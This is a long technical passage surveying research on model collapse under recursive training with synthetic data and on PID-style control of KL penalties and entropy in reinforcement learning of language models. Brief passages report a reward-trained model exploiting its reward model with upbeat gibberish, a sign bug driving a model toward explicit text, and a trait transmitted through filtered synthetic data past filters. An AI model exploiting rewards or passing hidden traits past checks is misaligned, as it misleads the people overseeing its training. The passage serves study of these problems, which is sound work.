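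How models change over many generations depends largely on what developers do with older data. Under replacement, each model trains only on samples from its predecessor. Under mixing, developers combine the latest model's samples with real data in every round and drop older synthetic samples. Under accumulation, they keep everything, so the training set grows. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, class the *Nature* experiments as essentially replacement. Those experiments are good evidence about a closed loop but much weaker evidence about the web, where old human writing remains and people keep adding more.

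### What a closed loop loses

The simplest generative model is a normal curve with a mean and a variance. Suppose that each generation draws *n* samples from the previous curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the distances come out slightly too small. On average,

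σ²(t+1) = (1 − 1/n) · σ²(t)

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, and about 37% of it remains after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and in the median run only about 13% remains. Larger samples slow the loss, so with 10,000 samples the same 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by only 1%.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance the same in every round. However, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that the expected standard deviation still shrinks geometrically to zero. Random errors from successive rounds multiply together, so a variance that falls by half must double to recover. With 100 samples per round, the median run loses almost two thirds of its variance in 100 rounds.

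The mean also drifts randomly, and in the maximum-likelihood version its root-mean-square distance from the starting point after 100 rounds is about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Later rounds don't correct this drift, because each model is fitted to data centred on its predecessor's mean. This is the borderline case of the eigenvalue condition, with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and it resembles the policing urn for two districts with equal crime.

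*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) extends the argument to exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that are fully determined by a limited set of averages. The class includes the normal curve and the model of a biased coin. Under maximum likelihood, the expected value of each average in the next round equals its present value. If the averages are also bounded, they eventually reach, by chance, a state they cannot leave. A coin model that starts with a 70% probability of heads has a 70% chance of ending up producing only heads and a 30% chance of ending up producing only tails. In the paper's simulations with small groups of binary variables, the final states matched this rule, and the time to collapse grew in proportion to the amount of data in each round.

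Rare outcomes disappear first. An outcome that a model produces 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples. If the outcome is missing, a model trained on those samples that estimates a separate probability for every outcome sets this one to zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Jangjoo and colleagues also find that the expected variety of output falls faster in models with more parameters.

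A closed loop can also fail in the opposite direction and end in random output. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) finds this by analyzing the stability of the training process.

A closed loop can stay near the truth if the amount of synthetic data grows quickly enough from round to round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) works through an example in which every fit has a small bias as well as random error. The estimate stays close to the truth if the sample size grows faster than the square of the round number, which means using more than 2,500 times as many samples in round 50 as in the first round. If the sample size grows only as the round number to the power 1.5, the biases add up without limit.

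### The stability theorem for mixed data

Bertrand and colleagues proved that real data can stabilise the loop even if none of the data are new. In their version of mixing, every round uses the same *n* real samples and adds samples from the latest model. The theorem concerns θ*, the parameters of the best model available, meaning the one with the highest expected log-likelihood on real data. It uses four constants:

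- λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, so each round adds λn synthetic samples.
- ε is the earth mover's distance between the real distribution and that of the best model. (In the previous section, the same letter measured how strongly people respond.)
- α measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best model. On real data, the expected log-likelihood curves downwards by at least α in every direction there.
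- L limits how fast this curvature can change from one data point to another, for models near the best one.

If λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2, retraining returns to the best model from any starting point close enough to it. The proof also assumes that εL < α, which ensures that retraining has a unique solution.

The first step is to show that θ* is a fixed point. By definition, θ* fits the real data best, and any model is the best fit to an unlimited supply of its own samples. So θ* is also the best fit to a training set that mixes real data with its own samples in any proportion.

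The next step is to compute the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the current parameters alters the next ones. In one dimension, suppose that the current model is a distance *d* from θ*. The likelihood of the real data then peaks at θ*, with some curvature A, while the likelihood of the synthetic data peaks a distance *d* away, with curvature B. The retrained model settles between the peaks, at a distance of

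λB / (A + λB) · d

The fraction is the loop gain. A and B can differ only because the best model is imperfect, and their difference is at most Lε. From this, Bertrand and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of the Jacobian:

λ(α + εL) / (α − λ(α + εL))

It is below 1 exactly when the theorem's condition holds.

If the best model matches the real distribution perfectly, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, or fewer than one synthetic sample for every two real ones. In this case A equals B, so the exact gain is λ/(1 + λ), which is the synthetic share of the training set and is below 1 for any finite λ. At λ = 0.4, the paper's upper bound on the gain is 0.67, while the true gain is 0.29. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the true gain is only 0.5. The bound is higher than the true gain because it subtracts the synthetic term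 in the denominator, where the exact formula adds it.

The condition is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary, at least for a perfect model. Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether a similar condition is necessary for imperfect models. They know only that λ must be finite in general, because the normal curve collapses without real data.

The theorem assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, each round adds a new error. A second theorem shows that when the gain is below 1, the total error is at most 1/(1 − gain) times the error of one round, apart from a factor that grows very slowly with time. The same multiplier appears in the first section's recommender loop.

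### Tests on image generators

Bertrand and colleagues tested two kinds of image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and also tested one of the generators on 70,000 photographs of faces. They kept all the real images in every round and varied λ between 0 and 1. In each round, they continued training the previous model for the equivalent of 20 passes through the real images. They measured quality mainly by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images.

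Every model that trained only on its own images deteriorated. When real images were mixed in, a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image in small steps) remained stable on CIFAR-10 at every ratio up to λ = 1, but on the faces only for λ below about 0.5. Even so, Bertrand and colleagues' sample faces from an equal mix look about as good as those from retraining on real images alone, so people can miss a drift that is measurable with FID.

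The CIFAR-10 result confirms that loops can be stable well outside the guaranteed range. The threshold for faces probably matches the theorem's 1/2 by coincidence, because the guaranteed limit is below 1/2 for any imperfect model.

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies training in which every round mixes new real data with the model's own output. If a fraction *r* of each round's data is real, mixing multiplies the model's divergence from the real distribution by (1 − *r*)², because the divergence is a squared measure. Training on the mixture then adds a new error. An error from *m* rounds ago is therefore multiplied by (1 − *r*)²ᵐ.

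They ran the loop for 20 generations on artificial data with five clusters in ten dimensions:

| Real share | Old error left after one round | After five rounds | Result after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | Samples spread out progressively |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | Moderate spreading, clusters preserved |
| 90% | 1% | Practically none | Stable throughout |

They found similar behaviour on small images of clothing. When 10% of the training data was real, the samples spread out, whereas a normal curve gets narrower with repeated fitting. A tester who looked only for a loss of variety could therefore miss this failure.

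Fresh data cannot remove the error that training adds in the latest round. Khelifa and colleagues prove that if this error never falls below some positive level and affects the finished samples, the divergence cannot vanish, however many rounds follow. If the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, the divergence stays bounded. The proofs apply only when each round's error is already small, and making it that small could require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. It is still unknown whether the loop approaches one particular distribution.

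### Keeping everything

Accumulation changes the loop because old data dilute each new batch. Suppose that a model estimates a mean from all the data so far, that every round adds a batch of equal size, and that *r* is again the real share of the new batch. Leaving out random noise, the error in round *t* follows

e(t) = (1 − r/t) · e(t−1)

The correction gain is r/t, where r is the share of real data in each batch and t is the number of rounds. The gain shrinks as old data accumulates, so an error fades roughly as t^(−r) instead of geometrically. After 100 rounds with r = 50%, the next ten rounds remove only about 5% of the remaining error. However, random noise averages out over all the batches.

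Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for the variance of this estimate in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. Under pure recursion, where only the first batch is real, the t-th batch moves the average by 1/t of its own random error. The total variance is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the variance of an estimate from one real batch, and this sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. The table compares this with the other regimes. Its values use the same unit and hold when synthetic samples have the correct spread around the model's current mean.

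| Data used in each round | Real share of new data | Variance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 0% | 100 |
| Latest batch only | 10% | 5.3 |
| Latest batch only | 50% | 1.3 |
| All batches | 0% (only the first batch is real) | 1.6 |
| All batches | 10% | 0.78 |
| All batches | 50% | 0.056 |
| All batches | 100% | 0.01 |

Fitting the model once to real data and never retraining it gives a variance of 1. Among the loops that contain synthetic data, only accumulation with new real data gives a lower variance. Pure recursion with accumulation is stable, but Amin and colleagues point out that a learner who ignored every batch after the first would do better.

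Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for accumulation with new real data. Suppose that a model's distance from the truth falls as n to the power −p when it trains on *n* real samples. In the contaminated loop, the distance then falls at least as fast as

t^(−min(p, r))

apart from a logarithmic factor when *p* and *r* are equal. The model still converges to the real distribution, but if the real share is smaller than *p*, the real share sets the guaranteed speed. For the mean, *p* is 1/2, and the formula from Amin and colleagues gives the same speeds on both sides of that value.

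Convergence is very slow when *r* is small. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds if *r* is 0.5, 16 times as many if it is 0.25, and about a thousand times as many if it is 0.1. A loop with 10% real data may therefore converge in theory but make no visible progress in any practical period. Models that already learn slowly, with a small *p*, lose less from contamination.

Wang and colleagues report that experiments with image generators and language models confirmed both the convergence and the change in its speed where *p* equals *r*. They also show that if the real data come from a biased source, the loop converges just as reliably to the biased distribution, as a control loop with an inaccurate sensor settles on the wrong value. If developers gradually correct the bias in new real data, the effects of the early bias fade.

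Earlier studies of accumulation had mixed results. According to Wang and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved that linear regression need not collapse if training retains the full original dataset, while Martínez and colleagues (2023) found that performance declined as they added synthetic data to a fixed real dataset. Briesch and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained language models on both new real data and synthetic data. The text remained largely coherent but became less diverse, so a test of coherence alone would have missed the decline.

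### Where accumulation fails

The convergence theorem assumes that the learner can fit any mixture of real and synthetic data at the same rate. Amin and colleagues study a case that violates this assumption, in which a classifier separates two classes with a single cutoff. In every round, some of the labels come from the previous classifier and the rest are correct. Standard learning, which chooses the cutoff with the fewest errors on all the data, can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic.

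If the current classifier mislabels a region and supplies 60% of the new labels, then 60% of the new labels in that region are wrong. A learner that minimises errors on those labels follows the majority and repeats the mistake. A generative model could represent the 60-40 split, but a single cutoff cannot. Amin and colleagues construct other learning algorithms whose error vanishes at any level of contamination, given unlimited computing time, so the data still contain the information needed to correct the mistake.

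In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) conclude that, for maximum likelihood estimation under standard assumptions, accumulating data across rounds can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks to zero. Amin and colleagues note that this result requires the sample size to grow over the rounds. Barzilai and Shamir also show that without some of these assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly even when the original data remain in the training set.

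Synthetic labels can also do damage before the final model trains. Analysts with thousands of variables often keep only those most strongly related to the outcome. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines what happens when each generation's labels determine which variables the next one keeps. The test used a dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 gene-expression variables, three selection methods, and 100 random splits into training and test data. Over the generations, the selected variables drifted away from those that would have been selected using real labels. Predictions became worse even when the final model trained on real labels, because it never saw the discarded variables. Accumulation prevents this only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the others; otherwise, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

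### One real data point per round

In a 2026 extended version of their paper in *Physical Review Letters*, Jangjoo and colleagues show that adding one outside data point in every round can prevent collapse in certain exponential families, even if the number of synthetic samples is very large.

In the coin model, once a generation produces only heads, every later generation will too unless outside data is added. If the training data includes real flips that sometimes come up tails, the fitted probability of heads drops slightly below 100%, and the next generation can produce tails again. This effect is tiny, but the random changes in each round are also tiny when there are many samples, and both shrink at the same rate as the number of samples grows.

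Preventing collapse is much less than learning the truth, however. Jangjoo and colleagues derive the stationary distribution, which describes where the model's parameters spend their time in the long run. It depends on the number of real points per round and not on the number of synthetic ones. For a fair coin with *m* real flips in each round, it implies that the model's probability of heads varies around 50% with a standard deviation of

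0.5 / √(2m + 1)

With one real flip per round, the model's estimate is equally likely to be any probability between 0 and 1. Even after millions of rounds, it is only as accurate as an estimate from three flips of a real coin. With 100 real flips per round, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 3.5 percentage points. The loop no longer collapses, but its parameters keep fluctuating instead of settling at a fixed point.

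A penalty on extreme parameter values can have a similar effect without outside data. Like leakage in a flight controller, it pulls the model towards a value the designer chose, so the model reflects that choice instead of its starting data. But for the Poisson distribution, a standard model of counts, Jangjoo and colleagues found that the loop collapsed to zero despite the penalty they tried, while a small amount of outside data prevented this.

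The researchers simulated groups of ten binary variables for ten million rounds, and the parameters closely followed the predicted distribution. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports evidence of similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. It also says that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but the paper says that the effect depends on the model and the outside data. Foffano's article, which has the same title as the paper, also notes that these models differ from realistic neural networks. Nobody has shown that one human sentence per training run would protect a language model from collapse.

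### Strong model collapse and the definition problem

Other researchers have found that even a small fraction of synthetic data in the training set can cause "strong model collapse", in which performance stops improving as the set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) cites this work for that finding and for the claim that larger models tend to make the problem worse.

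A simple average can behave this way. Suppose that real values have a standard deviation of 10, and that 1% of the data come from a generator whose values are 10 too high on average. The combined mean is then 0.1 too high. With 10,000 data points, the random error is also about 0.1. With a million, the random error falls to 0.01 but the bias is still 0.1, so the extra data improve the estimate very little.

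This example assumes that the generator never improves. In the loop that Wang and colleagues study, the latest model generates the synthetic data and learns from new real data in every round, so its bias also shrinks. The strong collapse result and the convergence theorem can both be correct because the first concerns the effect of adding data when the synthetic data have a fixed bias, while the second concerns the effect of running more rounds when that bias can shrink.

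Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different uses of the word "collapse". Shumailov and colleagues emphasise the loss of rare cases. Jangjoo and colleagues use the word to mean that the model ends up producing only a few possibilities. Wu and colleagues, who note that definitions vary across the literature, use it when the model's error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of real data.

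The choice of standard can determine whether the same loop counts as collapsed. Under pure recursion with accumulation, the variance in the table levels off near 1.6, so the loop has not collapsed by the standard of bounded error. But 100 batches of real data would have reduced the variance to 0.01, less than 1/160 of the loop's variance. Similarly, the coin model with one real flip per round keeps producing both heads and tails but learns almost nothing about the coin.

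Wu and colleagues' own theorem covers several models that learn from each other under mixing or replacement. A model can avoid collapse without receiving real data itself if every model it learns from, directly or indirectly, has a path back to a stable source, such as real data or a frozen model. But if one of its teachers trains only on its own output, the model collapses too, even if it also has a stable teacher. This helps explain why distillation can succeed with entirely synthetic labels, because the large model does not change while the small one learns from it.

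### Filtering, verification and current practice

One remedy is to remove synthetic data from the training set, which requires developers to recognise it first. Wang and colleagues consider filtering alone unlikely to be practical because detection is unreliable. Pages that mix human and AI writing may also be difficult to filter, and most pages in the Ahrefs study were mixed. Xie and Hu describe proposals to watermark generated content with hidden patterns that a detector can find later, but this helps only with content from generators that use watermarks.

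Developers can instead keep synthetic data and check its quality. Wang and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues (2025) showing that sufficiently effective verification can mitigate collapse. If each new model is as accurate as the data it was trained on, verification raises accuracy when the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. For example, if 60% of a model's answers are correct and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 90/30, or 3. Accuracy then rises from 60% to 82%, 93% and 98% over three rounds. If the checker accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would not change on average, and if it accepted wrong answers more often, accuracy would fall in every round.

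Verification therefore adds information from outside the loop, much as real data do, but only about what the checker measures. A correctness checker does not protect rare topics or unusual wording, which can still disappear through sampling. Xie and Hu explain that low-randomness settings make this worse because they remove unlikely outputs before the next model can train on them. They recommend watching for falling variety in the text and for early losses on rare subjects.

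Filters can also miss traits that a model passes on through synthetic data. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls, then used it to generate training data with no apparent connection to owls. A second model that started from the same base model and trained on these data acquired the preference, even when the researchers filtered the data first.

AI companies rarely publish how much of their training data is synthetic, so outsiders cannot tell which of these regimes best describes a commercial model. According to Skai.gr's *Τα μοντέλα AI θα αρχίσουν να «κανιβαλίζουν» τον εαυτό τους*, a Greek news report on the study in *Physical Review Letters*, full model collapse had not yet appeared in AI systems in use. This does not rule out a gradual loss of rare material. Detecting that loss would require comparing the model with one trained on the same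 amount of purely human data, which becomes harder to collect as more of the web is synthetic.

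## Automatic control of penalties and entropy in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, but how each output changes the model depends on its score. A language model answers a batch of prompts, and a sensor, usually an answer-checking program or a reward model, scores the answers. A training algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the changed model answers the next batch.

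Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues built an early version of this loop at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four continuations of a text, and the reward model learned to give the chosen one the highest score. About 5,000 choices were enough to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a more cheerful or descriptive style.

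The reinforcement learning loop has no target score, so it keeps raising the score even when a higher one no longer means a better answer. Developers therefore monitor two other quantities and often control them automatically.

### KL divergence and entropy

KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting version. If π is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer and ρ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, then

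KL = average of log(π/ρ) over the trained model's answers

KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. At a KL of 10 nats, a typical answer is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely under the trained model as under the starting one. Some developers report KL per token (a word or part of a word), which gives much smaller numbers.

A reward model learns from samples similar to those the starting model produces, so its scores become unreliable as the KL divergence from that model grows. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without limiting KL divergence, it produced ungrammatical strings of upbeat words.

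Entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are, as the average of −log(probability) over the tokens it produces. A model split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one split 98 to 2 has about 0.1. If entropy falls too low, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the loop rarely finds a better one to reward. If it rises too high, the answers become noisy and training can become unstable. High entropy does not prevent gibberish. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the KL limit with an entropy bonus, the model also produced strings of unconnected words.

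### The adaptive KL controller

The usual way to limit KL is to subtract a penalty from the score *r*:

R = r − β · log(π/ρ)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up with quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

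e(t) = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β(t+1) = β(t) · (1 + 0.1 · e(t))

The target KL was 10 nats for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one. If the KL is 15 nats and the target is 10, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2 and multiplies β by 1.02. β can therefore grow by at most 2% per update, so it takes about 35 updates to double and about 116 to increase tenfold. With one update per batch, a run of two million samples in batches of 1,024 has about 1,950 updates.

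If the starting model's scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and training finds the best possible model for each β, KL is 1/(2β²), so a 1% rise in β lowers KL by about 2%. Near the target, the controller changes β by a tenth of the relative error in KL, which in this case removes a fifth of that error. By the formulas in the first section, the loop is stable at this correction gain of 0.2 with a delay of up to seven updates.

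In real training, KL responds gradually to changes in β, and the controller accumulates past errors. Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller, but each update adds the latest error to the logarithm of β, so on that scale it is an integral controller. It also suffers from windup. KL is zero at the start of training, so the error is at its lower limit and β falls by 2% per update until KL reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β falls to 13% of its initial value, and restoring it takes at least another 102 updates, during which KL can overshoot the target.

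Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this controller in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, using an initial β of 0.05 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Ziegler and colleagues had also used. With the controller, the reward rose and then began to fall midway through training. Without it, both the reward and KL climbed higher.

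Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that the model had moved so far from the starting model that the penalty dominated the total reward. Training can then raise the total by moving the model back towards it, even if the score falls. Windup would produce this pattern, but so would a target that was too strict, and their plots show reward and KL but not β. The comparison also used only one random seed. In their other experiments, PPO was steadier with larger models, and they saw some instability even without the controller. They were also proposing a rival algorithm, which uses a fixed coefficient.

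### Why a learned penalty oscillates

Integral control also explains the behaviour of a more general method. To maximise reward while keeping some cost within a limit, researchers often subtract a penalty λ times the cost and let training adjust λ, which is called a Lagrange multiplier. The standard update is

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + K_I · (cost − limit)

with a floor at zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this is integral control, because λ adds up all the past violations.

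λ grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The penalty is then too strong and pushes the cost well below the limit. λ shrinks while the cost is below the limit, and by the time the cost returns, λ is too small to hold it there. The penalty therefore trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

A small model gives the size of the swings. Let *c* be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and let *p* be the penalty that would exactly balance the pull of the reward. If *c* changes at the rate p − λ and λ changes at the rate K_I · c, then starting from zero

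c = (p/√K_I) · sin(√K_I · t)

The oscillation never dies out. Raising K_I a hundredfold makes the swings ten times smaller and ten times faster. A proportional term, which adds K_P · c to the penalty, changes the equation to that of a spring with a damper:

c″ + K_P · c′ + K_I · c = 0

This version converges, and it does not oscillate if K_P is at least 2√K_I. In real training, the curvature of the reward and the cost can provide some damping even without a proportional term. The standard method can therefore converge too, but often only after many violations.

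### The PID Lagrangian experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested these ideas in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves towards a goal among randomly placed hazards. The robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost for touching hazards. Stooke and colleagues used PPO to train robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

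In most of the tasks, the standard method either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. In one task with the four-legged robot, with a K_I of 0.01 and cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, the cost swung around its limit during training. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the swings. In another task, raising K_I over several orders of magnitude made the oscillations smaller and faster, as in the small model, until they disappeared.

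The very fast settings reduced the reward, however. With a K_I of 0.1, the integral term removed the cost oscillations by swinging the penalty between its extremes. The robot was trained only for reward in one update and only for safety in the next, so it learned less about reaching goals. With a K_I of 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady, most of the cost oscillation disappeared and the rewards remained high. Across the range of settings, proportional control allowed high reward with few violations, which the standard method could not achieve at any K_I tested.

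A derivative term reacted to rising cost before the cost reached the limit. It removed the remaining overshoot and made the cost approach the limit more slowly, which would give someone monitoring the system more time to intervene.

The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the penalty has to be ten times larger to balance it, so the controller behaves as if its gains were ten times smaller. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Learning then followed nearly the same course when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

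### How EntroPIC controls entropy

*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies proportional and integral control to the entropy of language models as they learn mathematics. It adjusts how much the model learns from right and wrong answers, without adding a penalty to the reward.

The underlying algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Correct answers tend to be ones the model was already likely to give, so learning from them concentrates its probabilities and lowers entropy. Learning from wrong answers spreads the probabilities out and raises entropy.

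EntroPIC multiplies the positive examples by 1 + α and the negative ones by 1 − α. If *e* is the current entropy minus the target, then

α(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · (sum of earlier errors)

When entropy is too high, α is positive, which gives correct answers more weight and lowers entropy. (One appendix describes α as rising when entropy falls, which contradicts this formula and would drive entropy away from its target.) The code limits α to between −1 and 1, so at either extreme the model learns from only correct or only incorrect answers.

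Yang and colleagues change the weights only for tokens with a probability above 95%. In their tests, these tokens affected entropy more than unlikely ones did, and training was most stable when they left the other weights unchanged.

### The gain conditions

To prove convergence, Yang and colleagues approximate the effect of one update as a change in entropy of −C · α. The constant C is proportional to the learning rate and also depends on the model's current probabilities. With proportional control alone,

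e(t+1) = (1 − C · K_P) · e(t)

This is the correcting loop from the first section with a correction gain of C · K_P, so it is stable if that product lies between 0 and 2. With both terms, the loop also carries the sum of errors *S*:

e(t+1) = e(t) − C · (K_P · e(t) + K_I · S(t))

S(t+1) = S(t) + e(t+1)

The eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle if both gains are positive and C · (2K_P + K_I) is below 4. Yang and colleagues also give a Lyapunov function, which requires the stricter condition (1 − C · K_P)² < 1 − C · K_I. If K_P is zero, the two eigenvalues multiply to 1, so an oscillation never dies out, as with the Lagrange multiplier.

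The proof differs slightly from the code, which adds each error to the sum only after calculating α. This one-step delay adds the condition K_I < K_P, which the published gains (K_P = 1, K_I = 0.01) easily meet.

Integral action matters when something other than the controller pushes entropy up or down. Yang and colleagues expect such a drift in off-policy training, where the model learns from answers from a slightly older version of itself. Suppose C is 0.01 and the drift lowers entropy by 0.0005 per step. An α of −0.05 would cancel the drift, but a proportional controller with a gain of 1 produces that value only when entropy is 0.05 below the target, so entropy settles there. Integral action removes this error.

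The proportional term is also weak at these settings. With an entropy target of 0.1, the error cannot go below −0.1, so the term can shift the weights by at most 10% to raise entropy and cannot stop a drift that needs a larger correction.

If there is no drift, the sum of errors has to return to zero, so entropy must cross its target at least once. For the published gains, the equations give:

| C | Entropy first reaches the target after | Overshoot |
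|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 25 steps | About 7% |
| 0.01 | About 120 steps | About 30% |
| 0.001 | About 450 steps | About 64% |

A lower learning rate makes C smaller. This keeps the loop further from the upper limit on the gains, but the loop overshoots more because the proportional term weakens faster than the accumulated-error term.

The proof makes considerable approximations. It assumes that C stays constant, rewards are binary (right or wrong), the model can adjust each token's probability independently, and each update is small enough for a linear approximation. For on-policy training, where the model learns only from its own latest answers, it also assumes no drift and concludes that proportional control is enough. But entropy kept falling in the uncontrolled on-policy runs. If this drift persists under control, proportional control leaves a permanent error in on-policy training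 too.

### Training results

Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning step used eight answers to each of 512 problems, and 2,000 steps took about 20,000 GPU-hours. In the off-policy runs, they split each batch across four successive updates.

Without entropy control, on-policy entropy fell sharply after about 1,000 steps, and accuracy then declined. Three earlier methods of raising entropy let it rise uncontrollably, and with a fourth, AEC, it stayed above the target. EntroPIC held it near the target throughout. In the off-policy runs, only the version with integral action kept entropy near the target, as the theory predicts.

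The table gives average results on six sets of mathematics problems, with 4 or 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Method | Accuracy per attempt | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Initial model | 45.5% | 68.3% |
| On-policy | GRPO alone | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| On-policy | AEC | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| On-policy | EntroPIC | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Off-policy | GRPO alone | 49.3% | 69.4% |
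| Off-policy | EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, proportional and integral | 54.7% | 73.2% |

The evidence that EntroPIC controls entropy is stronger than the evidence that controlling entropy improves the model. The on-policy figures come from each method's best checkpoint. In a separate comparison of entropy targets, EntroPIC with the same target of 0.1 reached 57.4% accuracy per attempt and solved 72.5% of problems at least once. The 72.5% is 4.5 points below the corresponding figure in the table and slightly below GRPO's. The gain in accuracy per attempt looks more reliable, since both EntroPIC results exceed GRPO's.

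In the comparison of targets, raising the entropy target from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy per attempt from 57.4% to 56.0% but raised the share of problems solved at least once from 72.5% to 75.5%. The right target therefore depends on which measure matters more to the developer. The controller cannot choose the target, and Yang and colleagues list the need to set it by hand as a limitation.

They also switched the controller on partway through an ordinary GRPO run, shortly before entropy would have collapsed. Entropy stabilised at the target, and accuracy improved immediately. This resembles a step test, but they do not report a settling time or overshoot.

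### Choosing gains by the response

*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) uses a PID controller to adjust the KL penalty during two phases of reinforcement learning. The model being trained has 8 billion parameters and answers questions about images and videos, using tools to zoom in, outline objects, track them and read text. Control engineers often choose gains to produce a desired response, and Zhou chose them to keep the rise time (how long the output takes to cover most of the distance to a new target) under 200 steps and the overshoot below 10%.

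The target is 0.15 nats per token, within a permitted corridor of 0.10 to 0.20. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats work out at 0.25 and 0.42 per token, since their continuations were 24 tokens long. If *e* is the error in KL and *S* its running sum, the update is

β(t+1) = β(t) · [1 + 0.30 · e(t) + 0.05 · S(t) + 0.10 · (e(t) − e(t−1))]

The controller smooths the KL readings to reduce noise, leaves out the derivative term for the first 100 steps, and keeps β between 0.001 and 100. It also limits *S* to between −5 and 5 to prevent windup.

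As in the 2019 controller, the names of the three terms are misleading because the rule multiplies β. On the logarithm of β, the proportional term acts as an integral, the integral term acts as a double integral, and the derivative term supplies the proportional action that damps the loop. The limit on the running sum *S* is especially important because a positive sum keeps raising β even after KL has returned to its target. Each update raises β by 5% when *S* is 1 and by 25% when *S* is at its limit of 5, until errors of the opposite sign reduce *S*.

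In the second phase, the model kept learning while it answered questions without known solutions. Over 8,000 updates, its accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. The median KL was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19, so KL stayed almost entirely within the corridor. When Zhou removed the KL control, KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. These results show that some control was necessary, but they do not test the rise time or the overshoot, which would require a step test.

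Developers of other training loops could still use this approach. They can set a specification such as "under 200 steps, with less than 10% overshoot", measure whether the loop meets it, and repeat the test after changing the model or the learning rate. Zhou found that the same gains worked in both phases but recommends retuning them for models of other sizes.

The controlled quantity can also change meaning. In the second phase, the controller measures KL from a moving average of the model's recent versions, which trails the model by about 100 updates. The corridor therefore limits how fast the model changes, but by itself it does not limit how far the model drifts over 8,000 updates. Zhou separately states a limit of 0.2 on the KL from a frozen earlier version.

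### Steady training on a faulty reward

KL divergence measures how far a model has moved but not whether it has moved in a good direction. A coding error by Ziegler and colleagues reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, in a way that left the penalty working. The model kept writing fluent English while it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that people had rated lowest. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Without a working penalty, the model would probably have produced gibberish, which is easier to recognise as a fault.

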